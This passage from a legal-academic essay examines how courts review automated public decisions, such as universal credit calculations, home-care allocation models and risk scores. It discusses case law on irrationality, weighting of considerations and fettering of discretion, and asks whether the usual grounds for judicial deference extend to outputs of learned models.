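This matters less for the 22 hours, because the judge can see from the file that 22 is a possible award. The premise therefore holds without the model's test results. When the file cannot settle the matter, as with the FDA's prediction or a prisoner's risk score, the judge would have only the test results. She could use them to decide how far to trust the system, but not whether this result is defensible. If she defers, she accepts a risk of error that she can estimate for the whole group but not for the person in front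 of her.

### Universal credit: a fault in the rules

Courts have found faulty automation unreasonable, but the fault in the best English example was easy to describe. In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors*, in which Lady Justice Rose (2020) gave the main judgment, the government's universal credit computer counted two months' wages in one assessment period whenever a weekend brought a month-end payday forward.

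Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, earned £472 a month. She could keep the first £192 without losing benefit, and lost 63p of benefit for each further pound. In an ordinary month she lost 0.63 × (472 − 192), or about £176, which made £353 over two months. When both months' wages fell in one benefit period, she lost 0.63 × (944 − 192), or about £474, and had no wages in the other period to use the second £192 allowance on. This left her £121 worse off on the same earnings. In 2018 this happened four times to people with her dates, a loss of about £484. Her monthly benefit also swung between roughly £480 and more than £900. Another claimant, Claire Woods, turned down a promotion and took less skilled work with employers whose pay dates avoided the problem.

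Automation first helped the government in this case. A lower court had read the regulations as allowing officials to move a payment into the month it was for. Rose disagreed, partly because Parliament had meant a computer to make the calculation, so the inputs had to be ones that nobody needed to evaluate. She accepted that the computer was applying the regulations correctly, and then had to decide whether it was rational to leave them unchanged.

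The government's counsel conceded that the effect was arbitrary and that no policy required it, but argued that fixing it would cost too much. The system had already cost £1.3 billion, and a witness said that changing the calculation would cost at least £7.35 million and essentially mean rebuilding the calculator. Correcting one case by hand would take an official about an hour and a half. Rose was not persuaded. Weekends and bank holidays are predictable, and the government had amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". According to papers from 2012, officials had told a minister that the system might be programmed to notice sudden jumps in earnings, but nothing showed that anyone had raised the payday problem with him. Perhaps 85,000 people were affected, and the benefit was supposed to encourage work. Rose called the threshold for irrationality very high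 but held that the government's conduct met it.

*Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers's case note on the judgment, traces the problem to the design of the computer system. But the court found the legal fault in the regulations, which the program had applied correctly. Evidence that the program worked as intended, which is much of what Coglianese and Lehr ask for, would therefore have been no defence.

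The ruling did not automatically correct individual awards. A few days later, ministers told Parliament that they would not appeal and that they knew of around 1,000 affected people who had disputed their earnings, as Hansard's *Universal Credit* (2020) records. In the Upper Tribunal's *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), a claimant was still contesting four decisions from 2020, two of which the department had made after the ruling. The tribunal set aside all four as unlawful and told the department to decide them again.

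### Why *Pantellerisco* came out differently

Sharon Pantellerisco worked 16 hours a week caring for her grandmother, at the minimum wage of £8.21 an hour. The government capped her total benefits but lifted the cap for anyone who earned at least about £569 a month, the equivalent of 16 hours a week at that wage (16 × 8.21 × 52 ÷ 12). Her employer paid her about £525 every four weeks, so in eleven months out of twelve she fell £44 short and lost about £490 in benefit, although she worked exactly the hours the threshold was based on.

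In *R Pantellerisco v SSWP* (2020), the High Court judge was ready to give judgment when *Johnson* came out. He asked both sides for further arguments about it, then found the calculation irrational. The Court of Appeal overturned that finding in October 2021, according to Hall's *UC*, an update from the Child Poverty Action Group.

The size of the loss cannot explain the difference, since Pantellerisco stood to lose almost £5,400 a year, about eleven times as much as Johnson. The judges' general attitude cannot explain it either, since Lord Justice Underhill (2021) gave the judgment against her in *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* after agreeing with Rose in the earlier case.

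The cases seem to differ in how each result came about. No one had wanted Johnson's wages to count twice in one month. The tax authority already told employers to report the contractual payday when they paid early, so a correction would have brought the calculation closer to the principle behind it. In Pantellerisco's case, according to the evidence Underhill sets out, the government had deliberately chosen calendar months and defended the choice in Parliament, and it knew that some people were paid on other cycles. It had also based the threshold on money received rather than hours worked, partly because the automated feed from employers reported pay and the system was not designed to collect hours. Helping her would have meant giving up one of those choices, at least for people like her. Rose had already said that *Johnson* was not about people paid at other intervals.

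Reasonableness review works here much as it does for decisions by people. A court will intervene over an effect that serves nobody's purpose, but it leaves harsh results alone if they follow from a choice that the government was entitled to make. The court could tell these apart because both systems were rule-based. The claimants could identify the step that hurt them, and the government could explain why the step was there or admit that there was no reason. A body using an opaque learned model could not say whether there was a reason for the 22 hours, so the court would struggle to tell an accident from a policy.

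### American rulings on fair procedure

American claimants have had some success against faulty formulas, but mostly on grounds other than unreasonableness. In *K.W. v Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge in Idaho considered a statistical formula that the state used to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Many budgets had fallen sharply, and the state had at first refused to disclose the formula, claiming it was a trade secret. The claimants' experts later found serious problems with the data behind it. The judge held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits they were entitled to, in breach of due process. He required the state to fix the formula and keep testing it.

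The legal question in the Idaho case was what due process required, although "arbitrarily" makes it sound like reasonableness review. Coglianese and Lehr explain that courts answer that question by weighing the importance of what the person may lose, the risk of a mistaken decision and the burden on the government of doing better. The error rate bears directly on the second of these, so the claimants did not have to prove that every budget was indefensible. The case supports Coglianese and Lehr's view that courts can review a system's design and testing, but gives less support to their expectation that agencies will usually pass such review.

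The Arkansas home-care algorithm, which cut the amputee's hours because he had no "foot problems", failed on a narrower ground. It had replaced nurses who used their own judgment to set hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against its use, and in 2018 a trial judge struck down the rule that had introduced it because the department had not given the public proper notice. The litigation also revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy wrongly. That error would be hard to defend as reasonable, but the judge did not need to decide whether it was. A department that loses over notice can consult the public properly and then adopt the same formula again.

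Houston's school district rated teachers with a private company's secret algorithm and could dismiss those who scored badly. In 2017 a federal court rejected the teachers' claim that this was unconstitutionally irrational, because under that test the government needs only some reason that could support its action. The court allowed their procedural claim to continue because they could not check their scores without the data and the code. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had required less disclosure in 2016, when a convicted man objected to the use of a secret risk score in his sentencing. It held that he had enough information because he could see the list of variables and check his own answers. Coglianese and Lehr conclude from the two cases that an agency can keep parts of a system secret if the person affected still learns enough to challenge the result. Neither court ruled on whether the scores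 themselves were reasonable.

### Challenging a whole system in England

In Idaho, the claimants could win by showing that a formula was unreliable across many cases. That is difficult in England because of *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021). A man convicted of sexual offences against children challenged government guidance on when police may reveal such convictions to members of the public. He argued that the guidance should have told police more clearly to consider asking the offender for his views first. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in a judgment by Lord Sales, who later gave the lecture on AI and public law, and Lord Burnett.

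They held that a court should compare what the law requires with what the policy tells people to do. A policy is unlawful if it directs or encourages them to break the law, or if it misstates the law in a document that is meant to explain it fully. It is not unlawful merely because some officials who follow it will make mistakes. The judges did not want the answer to depend on a statistical analysis of how often officials would go wrong. In *BF (Eritrea)*, decided on the same day, the Court applied this approach to guidance on judging the age of young asylum seekers, and upheld it even though officers using it would sometimes mistake a child for an adult. (Statistics can matter more where the law itself forbids creating a risk, as it does with people's access to the courts.)

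If a claimant finds that a system misjudges 500 people in 10,000, the public body could reply that its policy is to use an accurate system, that no law forbids this policy, and that each of the 500 can bring a separate claim. But most of the 500 will not know that the system misjudged them. They normally have three months to start a claim, and a court that finds for one of them need not address the rest.

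The answer may depend on how the body uses the system. The guidance in *R (A)* was for police officers, who could follow it and still obey the law. If home-care staff must adopt the model's figure, nobody can correct an unlawful one before it reaches the claimant, and a court might decide that *R (A)* does not apply. No well-established English decision takes that view, so a careful claimant would probably challenge the instruction to staff rather than the model's error rate. An instruction to award the model's figure in every case arguably requires staff to disregard their statutory duty to weigh the considerations themselves, and *R (A)* allows a court to find that sort of contradiction without statistics.

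Claimants can also still rely on *Johnson* if they can describe the people a system harms and show that the harm serves no purpose. The claimants in *Johnson* needed only payslips and a calendar to do this. With a learned model, someone would have to run many files through it to discover, say, that it cuts the hours of people whose relatives visit in the evening, and the public body may be the only one that has those files.

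## What it means for a system to weigh considerations

Suppose someone did run those files and found that the home-care model takes six hours off an award when a relative visits in the evening. The public body could answer that the legislature let it decide how much such visits should count. This is the third premise of the argument for deference, that the choice among defensible outcomes belongs to the public body. If a statute lists considerations without ranking them, choosing an outcome largely means weighting them. A court that defers to the model's figure therefore assumes that someone weighted the considerations, and that it was the body the legislature intended.

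### The rule on weight

The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Tesco Stores Limited v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1995). Tesco and another developer, Tarmac, were competing to build a superstore in Witney, a congested Oxfordshire town with one bridge over its river. Tesco offered to pay the whole £6.6 million cost of a new road and crossing. The planning statute required the minister to have regard to all "material considerations". He thought a store would make the traffic only slightly worse and that the road therefore had little connection to it. He gave the offer little or no weight and chose Tarmac's site, which he thought marginally better. Tesco argued that he had ignored a material consideration, and the House of Lords rejected its challenge.

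Lord Keith said that courts decide which considerations are relevant, and that a decision-maker who wrongly leaves one out must think again. The decision-maker alone decides how much weight to give each relevant consideration, unless the weighting is irrational. Lord Hoffmann added that a planning authority may give a relevant consideration no weight at all if it has rational planning grounds. But it must not leave the consideration out because it forgot, or because it wrongly believed that the law or government policy excluded it. The outcome could be the same in each case, so a court needs to know why the consideration made no difference.

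*Sainsbury's Supermarkets Ltd v Wolverhampton City Council* (2010) also involved a promise of money from Tesco, this time to help restore a local listed building. The council planned to take Sainsbury's land by compulsory purchase to help Tesco build a supermarket. By four votes to three, the UK Supreme Court held that the restoration was an unrelated project, so the promise could not influence the decision to take the land. The council's freedom to decide how much weight to give a consideration did not apply, because an irrelevant consideration should have no weight.

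Canadian judges follow a similar rule about evidence. *Vavilov* tells them not to reweigh it except in exceptional circumstances.

The main Australian case is *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Limited* (1986). A minister had to decide whether to grant land to Aboriginal claimants. A mining company had written to the government to correct a report on the harm that the grant would do to its interests, but the department's summary left the correction out. The High Court of Australia accepted that a minister can rely on a summary, but ruled against him because this one omitted something he was bound to consider. (A form with a few boxes is also a summary, and a model that receives only the form cannot respond to anything the form leaves out.)

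Justice Mason also recognised an exception to the rule on weight. A court may intervene if the decision-maker gave too little weight to a relevant factor of great importance, or too much to one of no great importance. He preferred to call such a decision manifestly unreasonable. *High Court decision on judicial review for legal unreasonableness*, by the law firm Maddocks, lists this kind of error among the ways a decision can fail. The exception gives Australian judges some control over weight, but they can use it only if they know roughly how much weight the decision-maker gave each factor.

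If a statute does not list what a body must consider, a court following *Peko-Wallsend* will treat a factor as compulsory only if the statute's subject matter, scope and purpose imply that it is. Many factors are therefore optional. For example, an official awarding home care might be allowed, but not required, to consider that the claimant's daughter lives an hour away.

The name of an input, such as "income", does not show whether a system considered the right thing. *Addressing Disconnection* (Huggins, 2021) describes the error in Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme. The law based each payment on what the person earned in that fortnight, but the software took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000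 every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. The government could not have defended this as a choice about how much weight to give income, because the statute specified which income mattered.

Huggins points out that an Australian agency cannot ask a federal court for an advance ruling on whether its software applies the statute correctly, because those courts decide only live disputes. English courts have sometimes given advance rulings when there was a clear public interest.

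### Weight as a number

In a points table, the weight of a consideration is a number that someone chose, such as the 10 hours the home-care body's table adds for falls. Sales notes that traditional statistical models are similar in that people select the variables and each variable has an identifiable coefficient. Learning algorithms find their own patterns, and their results do not tie explanatory power to particular variables.

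A small formula shows why. Let $a$ be 1 if a claimant has fallen repeatedly and 0 if she has not. Let $b$ be 1 if she is alone at night and 0 if she has company. A model calculates

$$\text{score}=0.5a+0.3b+0.4ab$$

and the body adds one hour to a basic award for every 0.1 of score. If the claimant has company at night, repeated falls raise her score from 0 to 0.5, which is worth 5 hours. If she is alone, they raise it from 0.3 to 1.2, which is worth 9. The weight of the falls therefore depends on another fact about her.

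There is nothing improper about that, since a careful official would also worry more about a fall that nobody would hear. The public body could write the same rule into its table by adding 4 hours for people with both problems. Anyone can list the four possible scores for two yes-or-no facts, but 30 such facts have more than a billion combinations, and a learned model may weigh the falls differently in many of them. Nobody could set out that weighting in a form that the head of the public body could read and approve.

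Developers often summarise such a model with the Shapley method. For a claimant who has fallen and is alone at night, the falls contribute 0.5 if the method adds them first and 0.9 if it adds them second, an average of 0.7. Being alone contributes 0.3 or 0.7, an average of 0.5. The two averages add up to her score of 1.2, so the body could tell her that she gets 7 extra hours for the falls and 5 for being alone at night.

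The arithmetic is correct, but she could easily misunderstand it. If the body later decided that she had not fallen, she would lose 9 hours, not 7. If it decided that she had company at night, she would lose 7, not 5. The difference arises because she gets 4 of the hours only if she has fallen and is also alone at night. The Shapley method divides those 4 hours equally between the two factors by mathematical convention, and nobody at the body decided that the falls deserved half.

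The figures also depend on whom she is compared with. The earlier ones compare her with somebody who has neither problem. Compared with somebody who has also fallen but has company at night, she gets 7 more hours, and the method credits all 7 to her being alone at night and none to the falls. A claimant who says the body ignored her falls could accurately cite that zero, and the body could just as accurately reply with the earlier figure of 7 hours for the falls.

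Attributions across many files could still help a court judge whether a required consideration made any difference. If the contribution of falls is close to zero whichever comparison is used, and rerunning the files without the falls changes almost nothing, the model is probably not responding to them. This assumes that the attribution method describes the model accurately, which is uncertain for anything much more complex than this formula. Such evidence cannot show whether 7 hours is the right amount for repeated falls, or whether anyone thought so.

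A language model may not have a fixed list of inputs. If it writes that the falls outweigh the daughter's help, a court cannot rely on that sentence and would have to estimate each fact's weight from repeated runs in which only that fact is changed.

### Factors a model receives but barely uses

*Machine Rulemaking* gives an example of weights that a court cannot see. Suppose a statute requires the FDA to consider three factors when it regulates a drug. The agency trains a model on data about all three and supplies all three for each new drug, so the agency appears to have considered everything it should. But the model might place 99.99% of its weight on two of them, or rely on a forbidden fourth factor that it inferred from the data, and nobody could discover this from the model's design.

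The neglected factor is the harder legal problem, because *Tesco* lets a decision-maker give a relevant consideration no weight. Suppose the home-care model relies almost wholly on the severity of a person's disability and the help available at home, and hardly at all on her risk of harm. The body might test the model, notice this and conclude that severity already accounts for most of the risk, because the people who fall are mainly those who cannot stand unaided. The body would then have made a choice about weight, and a judge could examine its reason. The judge might still reject it, since the statute expressly requires the body to weigh the risk of harm, and an Australian judge could use Justice Mason's exception.

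If the body never tested the model, it is more like a minister who forgot a relevant consideration. The model and the award are the same whether or not the body tested the model, but Lord Hoffmann's distinction depends on why the factor was given no weight, and a body that did no testing has no reason to give.

The forbidden factor raises no question of deference, because the court decides what is relevant, but its use is hard to prove. Suppose the home-care statute forbids the body to consider a claimant's savings. Even if staff deleted the savings from every file, the model might still infer them from her address or a stay in a private hospital. To prove this, she would need to compare people who are alike in severity, help and risk, and show that their awards still vary with their savings. Showing only that wealthier people get fewer hours would not be enough, because they may be less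 disabled on average, in which case a lawful weighting would produce the same pattern. Huggins lists as an open question whether courts can sensibly review weight in opaque systems.

### Policy or fettering

A body that chooses its weights before anyone applies may be making policy, which is lawful, or it may be unlawfully fettering its discretion, meaning that it no longer decides the individual case. Sales cites *British Oxygen* (1971) for the English rule. A government department could give firms grants for new equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item costing less than £25. It refused British Oxygen, which had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and the House of Lords upheld the refusal. A department with many applications can adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided that it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

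Under the planning guidance that Lord Hoffmann quoted in *Tesco*, a policy can indicate how much weight a consideration should have, but it cannot make a relevant consideration irrelevant. The American grid for disability claims, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Heckler v Campbell*, also allowed claimants to argue that it did not apply to them.

Consistency is a good reason to settle weights in advance. Sales points out that officials who handle very large numbers of immigration or welfare cases cannot check their reasoning against every earlier decision, whereas an automated system can apply the same approach to every case.

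The home-care body's table would therefore be acceptable as a starting point. The body errs by adopting the figure unchanged. Suppose the claimant writes that her daughter is going into hospital next month and cannot visit. She has something new to say, but the table has no row for it and the staff have no power to add one.

McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, claims more generally that an algorithm is never itself "a site of discretion". Some decisions need no discretion. Vancouver will license a dog for any owner who fills in the form and pays, so software can issue the licence. But the city also has stricter rules for dogs with a known tendency to attack without provocation, and someone has to judge whether a particular dog has that tendency. For McCann, this judgment means reasoning about the factors that the legislature and the circumstances make relevant,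 and committing oneself afresh to what the law requires for this person. Software that follows fixed instructions fetters the discretion. Software with some randomness built in gives varying answers, but they vary by chance rather than through judgment.

The test in *British Oxygen* is whether a new fact can change the decision, and making a rule more complex does not by itself allow that. A defender of learned models might say that they are far less rigid than a table, since the scoring formula counted falls as 5 hours or 9 depending on the claimant's nights. McCann replies that any such variation stays within boundaries fixed beforehand. This seems right for a model that only produces a score, because the daughter's stay in hospital cannot affect the score unless the developers gave the model some input that reflects it.

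The argument is weaker against language models. A language model could detect from the claimant's letter that the evening visits are about to stop and raise the award, although nobody had planned for that situation. Its behaviour may be a mixture of fixed calculation and chance, but some philosophers would say the same of a human brain, and nobody concludes from this that officials have no discretion. Only the requirement that someone commit to the decision remains, and it has more to do with who answers for the result than with whether the weights were fixed.

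McCann wants public bodies to keep using such systems, but as tools. In one hypothetical case, an animal charity with a statutory power to rehome abandoned dogs uses an algorithm to recommend whether to approve an adoption. An employee looks at the answers the algorithm has highlighted on the adoption form, reads the rest for anything that counts against the recommendation, finds nothing and follows it. According to McCann, she has exercised discretion. She would not have done so if her employer had made the recommendation binding, or had set a daily quota of forms that she could meet only by accepting every recommendation.

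McCann infers from Canadian case law that an agency should not force its decision-makers to use an algorithm unless the legislature has told it to. The cases concern tribunals that tried to make their members more consistent. In *Tremblay* (1992), two members of a Quebec tribunal had drafted a decision to refund a welfare recipient for the cost of some bandages. Under the tribunal's procedure, the draft went to a meeting of all the members, most of whom disagreed with it, and one of the two changed her mind. The Supreme Court of Canada objected to a process that sought a consensus in advance "by persons not responsible for deciding the case".

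Even an optional tool can change how an official weighs considerations. McCann cites research by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, which found that risk scores can make people's estimates of risk more accurate but also make them more risk-averse, leading to more refusals. An official who sees a precise figure for one consideration and only a paragraph about the others may give the figure more weight than she otherwise would. She is free to depart from it and may sincerely believe she has weighed everything herself.

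### Whose weighting it is

Sometimes the legislature sets the weights itself. Canada's first income tax statute, passed in 1917, contained a formula for the tax due, and software that applies such a formula carries out the legislature's choice. A statute can also rank considerations without giving them numbers. For example, English courts deciding where a child should live must treat the child's welfare as paramount. In both cases the weight is part of the law, so a body that got it wrong could not defend the error as a matter of discretion. The home-care statute does not rank its three considerations, so the weighting has to come from outside the statute.

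The weight may come from the people who built the system. A contractor's engineers might decide that falls are worth 10 hours, a choice the legislature did not give them. This need not invalidate the decision. Ministers routinely adopt policies that others have drafted, and if the head of the home-care body reads the table, understands it and has a reason for the 10, the weight becomes the body's own. Accepting the result is not enough. In *Muliadi* (1986), a case that McCann cites, a Canadian visa officer had adopted a decision by someone who had no authority to make it. The court said that he could take information from that source, but "it remained his duty to decide the matter".

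In a learned model, the engineers don't choose the 10 either, because the weights come from past awards. A public body could argue that past awards are the best source, since its own officials made them under the same statute.

The model learns which factors went along with high awards, and these may differ from the factors officials gave weight to. Suppose people who had fallen received 10 more hours on average, 4 because of the falls and 6 because they were more severely disabled. If the old files recorded severity badly, the model may attribute all 10 hours to the falls. It could then predict awards quite well but misrepresent how officials weighed the two factors.

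Officials may also have disagreed. If half of them added 6 hours for repeated falls and half added 10, a model fitted to all their awards will typically add about 8, which none of them chose. That compromise may be harmless for hours of care, but it is stranger when officials disagree about policy. Before *Tesco*, the city council in Plymouth had invited supermarket developers to pick from a menu of community benefits and said it would take into account how much they were willing to pay. The Court of Appeal upheld this. The minister in *Tesco* took nearly the opposite approach because he wanted to be fair to developers who offered less. Lord Hoffmann thought both policies were lawful and that it was up to planning authorities to choose between them. A model trained on decisions of both kinds might give such offers half the weight they had in Plymouth, even though no authority had decided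 they deserved that weight.

A model trained on past decisions could preserve officials' biases indefinitely, as *Machine Rulemaking* warns. It could also preserve weightings that were reasonable at the time but may no longer be. For example, officials may have been right to count on evening visits from relatives when families lived nearby, but their successors might count on them less. Officials can adjust their practice case by case, but a fixed model keeps the old weighting until someone retrains it. The objection in *Tremblay* arguably applies here, because a body that must follow such a model is bound by a consensus among people who never saw the claimant's file.

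A body can still make a learned model's weighting its own, at least in part. Before using the model, it could invent a few hundred claimants, vary one fact at a time and see how the hours change. It could then reject any change it would not defend and record why it accepts the others. It would not have tested every combination of facts, so staff would need the power to depart from the model when a case looked unlike those tested.

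The six hours the model deducts for evening visits could then be a lawful choice. If the body had found this effect in its tests and accepted it because a relative who comes every evening does about six hours of the work each week, a court would have a judgment about weight to respect, even though the model produced the number first. The body would be in a much weaker position if it learned of the effect from the claimant's expert. It could offer the same explanation in court, but *Chenery* and *Ermakov* would count against that explanation because it would not have been the body's reason when it made the award.

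## Why courts defer, and whether the grounds extend to systems

Suppose the home-care body found the six-hour deduction for evening visits during testing, accepted it and recorded why. A judge who would have deducted only three hours still needs a reason to accept six. Courts and scholars usually give four reasons: the legislature gave the choice to the body, the body knows more about the subject than a judge, it must decide many cases on limited information, and it has justified its decision. Those courts and scholars were thinking of organisations run by people, and it is not obvious that any of the four reasons covers a figure that a system produced.

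### The legislature's choice

A judge who replaces the body's figure with her own makes a choice that the legislature gave to the body. This ground for deference requires only that the body stay within its powers, not that it be wise. Daly says *Vavilov* promotes "electoral legitimacy" because it makes the legislature's intentions central both to choosing the standard of review and to applying it.

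American courts now distinguish sharply between what a statute means and how an agency uses the discretion the statute gives it. For forty years they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice named after the *Chevron* case of 1984. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright*, and judges now decide for themselves what federal statutes mean. They still defer to an agency's discretionary and factual judgments. The Court confirmed this in *Seven County* (2025), a dispute over how thoroughly an agency had to study the environmental effects of a planned railway in Utah.

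Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, reads the two rulings as requiring separate steps. A court first decides, without deference, whether the agency has any power to act, how far that power extends, and whether the constitution allowed Congress to grant it. Only then does it ask whether the agency acted arbitrarily, and at that point Bolinder wants it to be very lenient. He cites a 1936 case about accounting rules for telephone companies, in which Justice Cardozo said that an unwise or burdensome order should stand unless it was "the expression of a whim rather than an exercise of judgment". (Some lawyers think that the discretion Congress can still grant will bring *Chevron* back under another name. Bolinder disagrees, provided that courts keep the steps apart.)

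A learned model makes it hard to separate questions of legal meaning from questions of judgment. Suppose some officials counted a relative's occasional visits as "help available at home", while others thought the phrase covered only regular help. A model fitted to all their awards might deduct two hours for occasional visits. That figure combines the officials' disagreement about what the statute means, which an American judge must resolve herself, with their judgment about how much help is worth, to which she should defer. The model has no separate step for interpreting the phrase, so she cannot accept one part of the deduction and reject the other. To keep the two questions separate, the body would have to decide what the phrase means before building the model, and then check that the model's awards are consistent with that reading.

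Cardozo's phrase also fits an automated decision awkwardly. If no one at the body knows about the two hours, the deduction is neither a whim nor an exercise of the body's judgment.

The statute gives the choice to the public body and does not mention its software or the company that supplied it. The body could argue that legislatures know public bodies use computers, and that authority to make a decision includes authority to choose the tools. That argument works for a spreadsheet that adds up hours, but not for a tool that settles questions the statute left to the body.

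Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, explain the difficulty by separating three questions about power: who may exercise it, how, and for what ends. They consider legitimacy a matter of the first. They imagine a brilliant investor who cares about a friend who is careless with money. She would manage his finances better than he does, but that does not entitle her to take them over. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency are likewise standards for using power well, and none explains why a particular person or company should have it.

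They assume that an already legitimate power needs no new justification when its holder uses a computer. But they think a new relationship arises when outside experts start making policy choices, or when automation substantially changes how someone decides. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, gained influence over whether people stayed in jail before trial, which had been the state's decision. The home-care body's statutory power does not automatically cover a supplier's choice of how much weight to give falls.

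Stone and Mittelstadt argue that public acceptance does not fill the gap, because people can be wrong about who is entitled to power. The public thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until their misconduct came out. People are especially likely to make this mistake with automated systems, which often look objective, may be proprietary, and become so familiar that people stop questioning them. If most home-care claimants accept their awards, they may do so only because they assume the computer is right.

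Consent does not justify deference either. Consent must be informed and voluntary, and it is not voluntary when someone who cannot wash without help has no reasonable alternative to the only body that can pay for that help.

Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which elected institutions permit a use of power and set its limits. Voters need not be involved in technical choices. The state licenses insurers, tells them how much capital to hold and forbids them to discriminate, but leaves them to set each premium. A legislature could allow the home-care body to use a model, say what it must take into account and leave the engineering to specialists. Citizens do not have equal influence over legislatures, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat the resulting legitimacy as a matter of degree.

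Their theory is a moral one, and a judge has to apply a statute even if it gives someone a power they would consider illegitimate. But it matches the legal point that, if the statute does not mention models, the legislature's choice supports deference only to what the body itself decided, such as its recorded reasons for the six hours. The model's accuracy does not extend that authority to weights that nobody at the body has considered.

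### Expertise

Courts also defer to specialists because specialists are more likely to be right. The best-known American example is the Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider the environmental effects of nuclear plants before it licensed them. It decided to assume that certain waste would have no significant effect once it was in permanent storage. A lower court found this arbitrary, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to none. Justice O'Connor wrote that the Commission was making predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science", and that a court reviewing such predictions, as opposed to simple findings of fact, must generally be "at its most deferential".

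A public body does not become an expert on home care by using a learned model it cannot explain. It might claim the same deference the Commission received in *Baltimore Gas*, because the model also makes predictions that a judge is poorly equipped to check. But the uncertainty in that case was about what would happen to the waste. The Commission knew what it had assumed, and other scientists could argue with the assumption. In the home-care case, the facts about the claimant are fairly clear, but nobody understands the method the body chose for turning them into hours.

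Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, argue that automation can undermine the case for having agencies at all. They say that legislatures give agencies great power because agencies have expertise and can adapt quickly to changing conditions, and that an agency gives up both advantages when it automates. In a short essay with the same title, Citron and Calo (2019) describe computers that end cancer patients' Medicaid, public health cover for Americans on low incomes, and refuse people food stamps. They say that twentieth-century agencies generally used computers to assist officials, but that computers now make some of the decisions themselves.

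Their point about nimbleness applies to the home-care model, which keeps its old weighting until someone retrains it. The remaining staff may not notice that the model is out of date, because they no longer talk to families about how many hours they need. The people who could correct the model may know even less about care. The Knight Institute's *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?*, an essay on environmental and health regulation, observes that advanced models bring in experts who are skilled in data science but may be inexperienced in the subject.

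Calo and Citron think agencies should keep using technology but adopt a tool only if it strengthens the expertise and flexibility that justify the agencies' power. A program that searches thousands of files for claimants whose circumstances have changed could do that.

Coglianese, who with Lehr defended opaque models in court, is more optimistic in his own essay. He expects algorithms to make more accurate decisions and thinks they might be more faithful agents of democratic institutions than officials are. He worries most that an automated state would lack empathy, but warns against exaggerating how much empathy officials show now. The wide gap between asylum judges in San Francisco lends his argument some support, since the judges are unlikely to all be following Congress's instructions faithfully.

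Stone and Mittelstadt object to Calo and Citron for a different reason. They argue that if expertise made power legitimate, an agency that fully understood its software would be entitled to use it even without authorisation. This is a fair criticism of a theory about who may hold power, but it matters less in judicial review, where a legislature has already given the body its power and a judge is deciding how far to trust the body's judgment.

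### Whether accuracy can stand in for expertise

If expertise matters because it makes a decision more likely to be right, a court might accept proof of accuracy instead, and for some questions it should. Suppose the home-care body has to predict which claimants will go into hospital after a fall within a year. If its model predicts correctly for 85% of claimants and experienced officials do so for 75%, the model's test results are a better reason to trust its predictions than an official's years of service are to trust hers. In Perry's terms, the judge is giving weight to a judgment because it is reliable, and she can measure how reliable it is.

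Nothing that happens later shows how many hours of care a claimant should have received. Developers can only compare a model's awards with officials' awards, so "accuracy" here means agreement with officials. Suppose officials gave an average of 22 hours to people who had fallen at night, and a later medical review finds that such people need about 26. A model that awards them 22 hours would score almost perfectly on the old files, while one that awards 26 would appear to be four hours too high, even though its awards better match what these people need.

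Some questions have no correct answer to measure. For example, two tools for deciding which of 1,000 defendants to release before trial might each make 150 mistakes. Tool A wrongly detains 100 people and wrongly releases 50, while Tool B wrongly detains 50 and wrongly releases 100. If wrongful detention is twice as bad as wrongful release, A's mistakes have a total weight of 250 and B's a total of 200, so B is better. If wrongful release is twice as bad, the totals are reversed and A is better. Stone and Mittelstadt use the same kind of choice to show how reasonable people can disagree, since the answer depends on how they judge the effects of imprisonment on work, mental health and relationships, and the harm to the community when someone is wrongly imprisoned.

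Statutes often leave this sort of judgment to public bodies. Whether a daughter's visits should reduce her mother's award depends partly on how much the state may fairly expect of daughters. Testing can show how many hours the model deducts for the visits, and perhaps how much help they provide, but not what the state may fairly expect. Officials have no scientific expertise on that either. A court defers to their judgment mainly because the legislature assigned the decision to them.

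Defenders of learned models can also argue that human experts cannot always explain their judgments either. In *Thin Rationality Review*, Gersen and Vermeule (2016) call such unexplained knowledge tacit expertise. Agency staff who have dealt with car companies for years may sense when an executive is bluffing about what a new rule would cost, but be unable to prove it to a judge. They argue that if courts insist on a full explanation, agencies will offer reasons that are easy to state instead of their real ones. They distinguish between having reasons and giving them. A learned model's outputs may also rest on good grounds that nobody can put into words.

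Gersen and Vermeule admit that an agency could invent tacit expertise to cover a bad decision, so they suggest how judges can tell when it is likely to be genuine. A claim of tacit expertise is most plausible where a decision turns on experience of particular people and places, and less so where it turns on general facts that could be expressed as statistics. A learned model's knowledge is entirely statistical, so their main test counts against it, even though the model may be as hard to explain as tacit expertise.

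After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, its designers relied on computer simulations. The opinions of engineers who had worked on live tests carried the most weight, because they had shown that they knew when to trust the computer models and when not to. That judgment was part of their tacit expertise, and they warned that younger colleagues were starting to believe the calculations completely. An official who has visited hundreds of claimants at home may also be able to tell when a system is wrong, but her experience gives a court no reason to defer to a system's figure that she was not allowed to change.

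Gersen and Vermeule also take reputation into account. Judges who see the same agency often will learn how far to believe it, and should become more sceptical if it keeps relying on expertise it cannot explain. A system could acquire a reputation too, if courts regularly saw how its decisions turned out. But a supplier may replace the model with a new version that behaves differently, and courts could then infer little about the new version from the old one's record.

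### Volume and uncertainty

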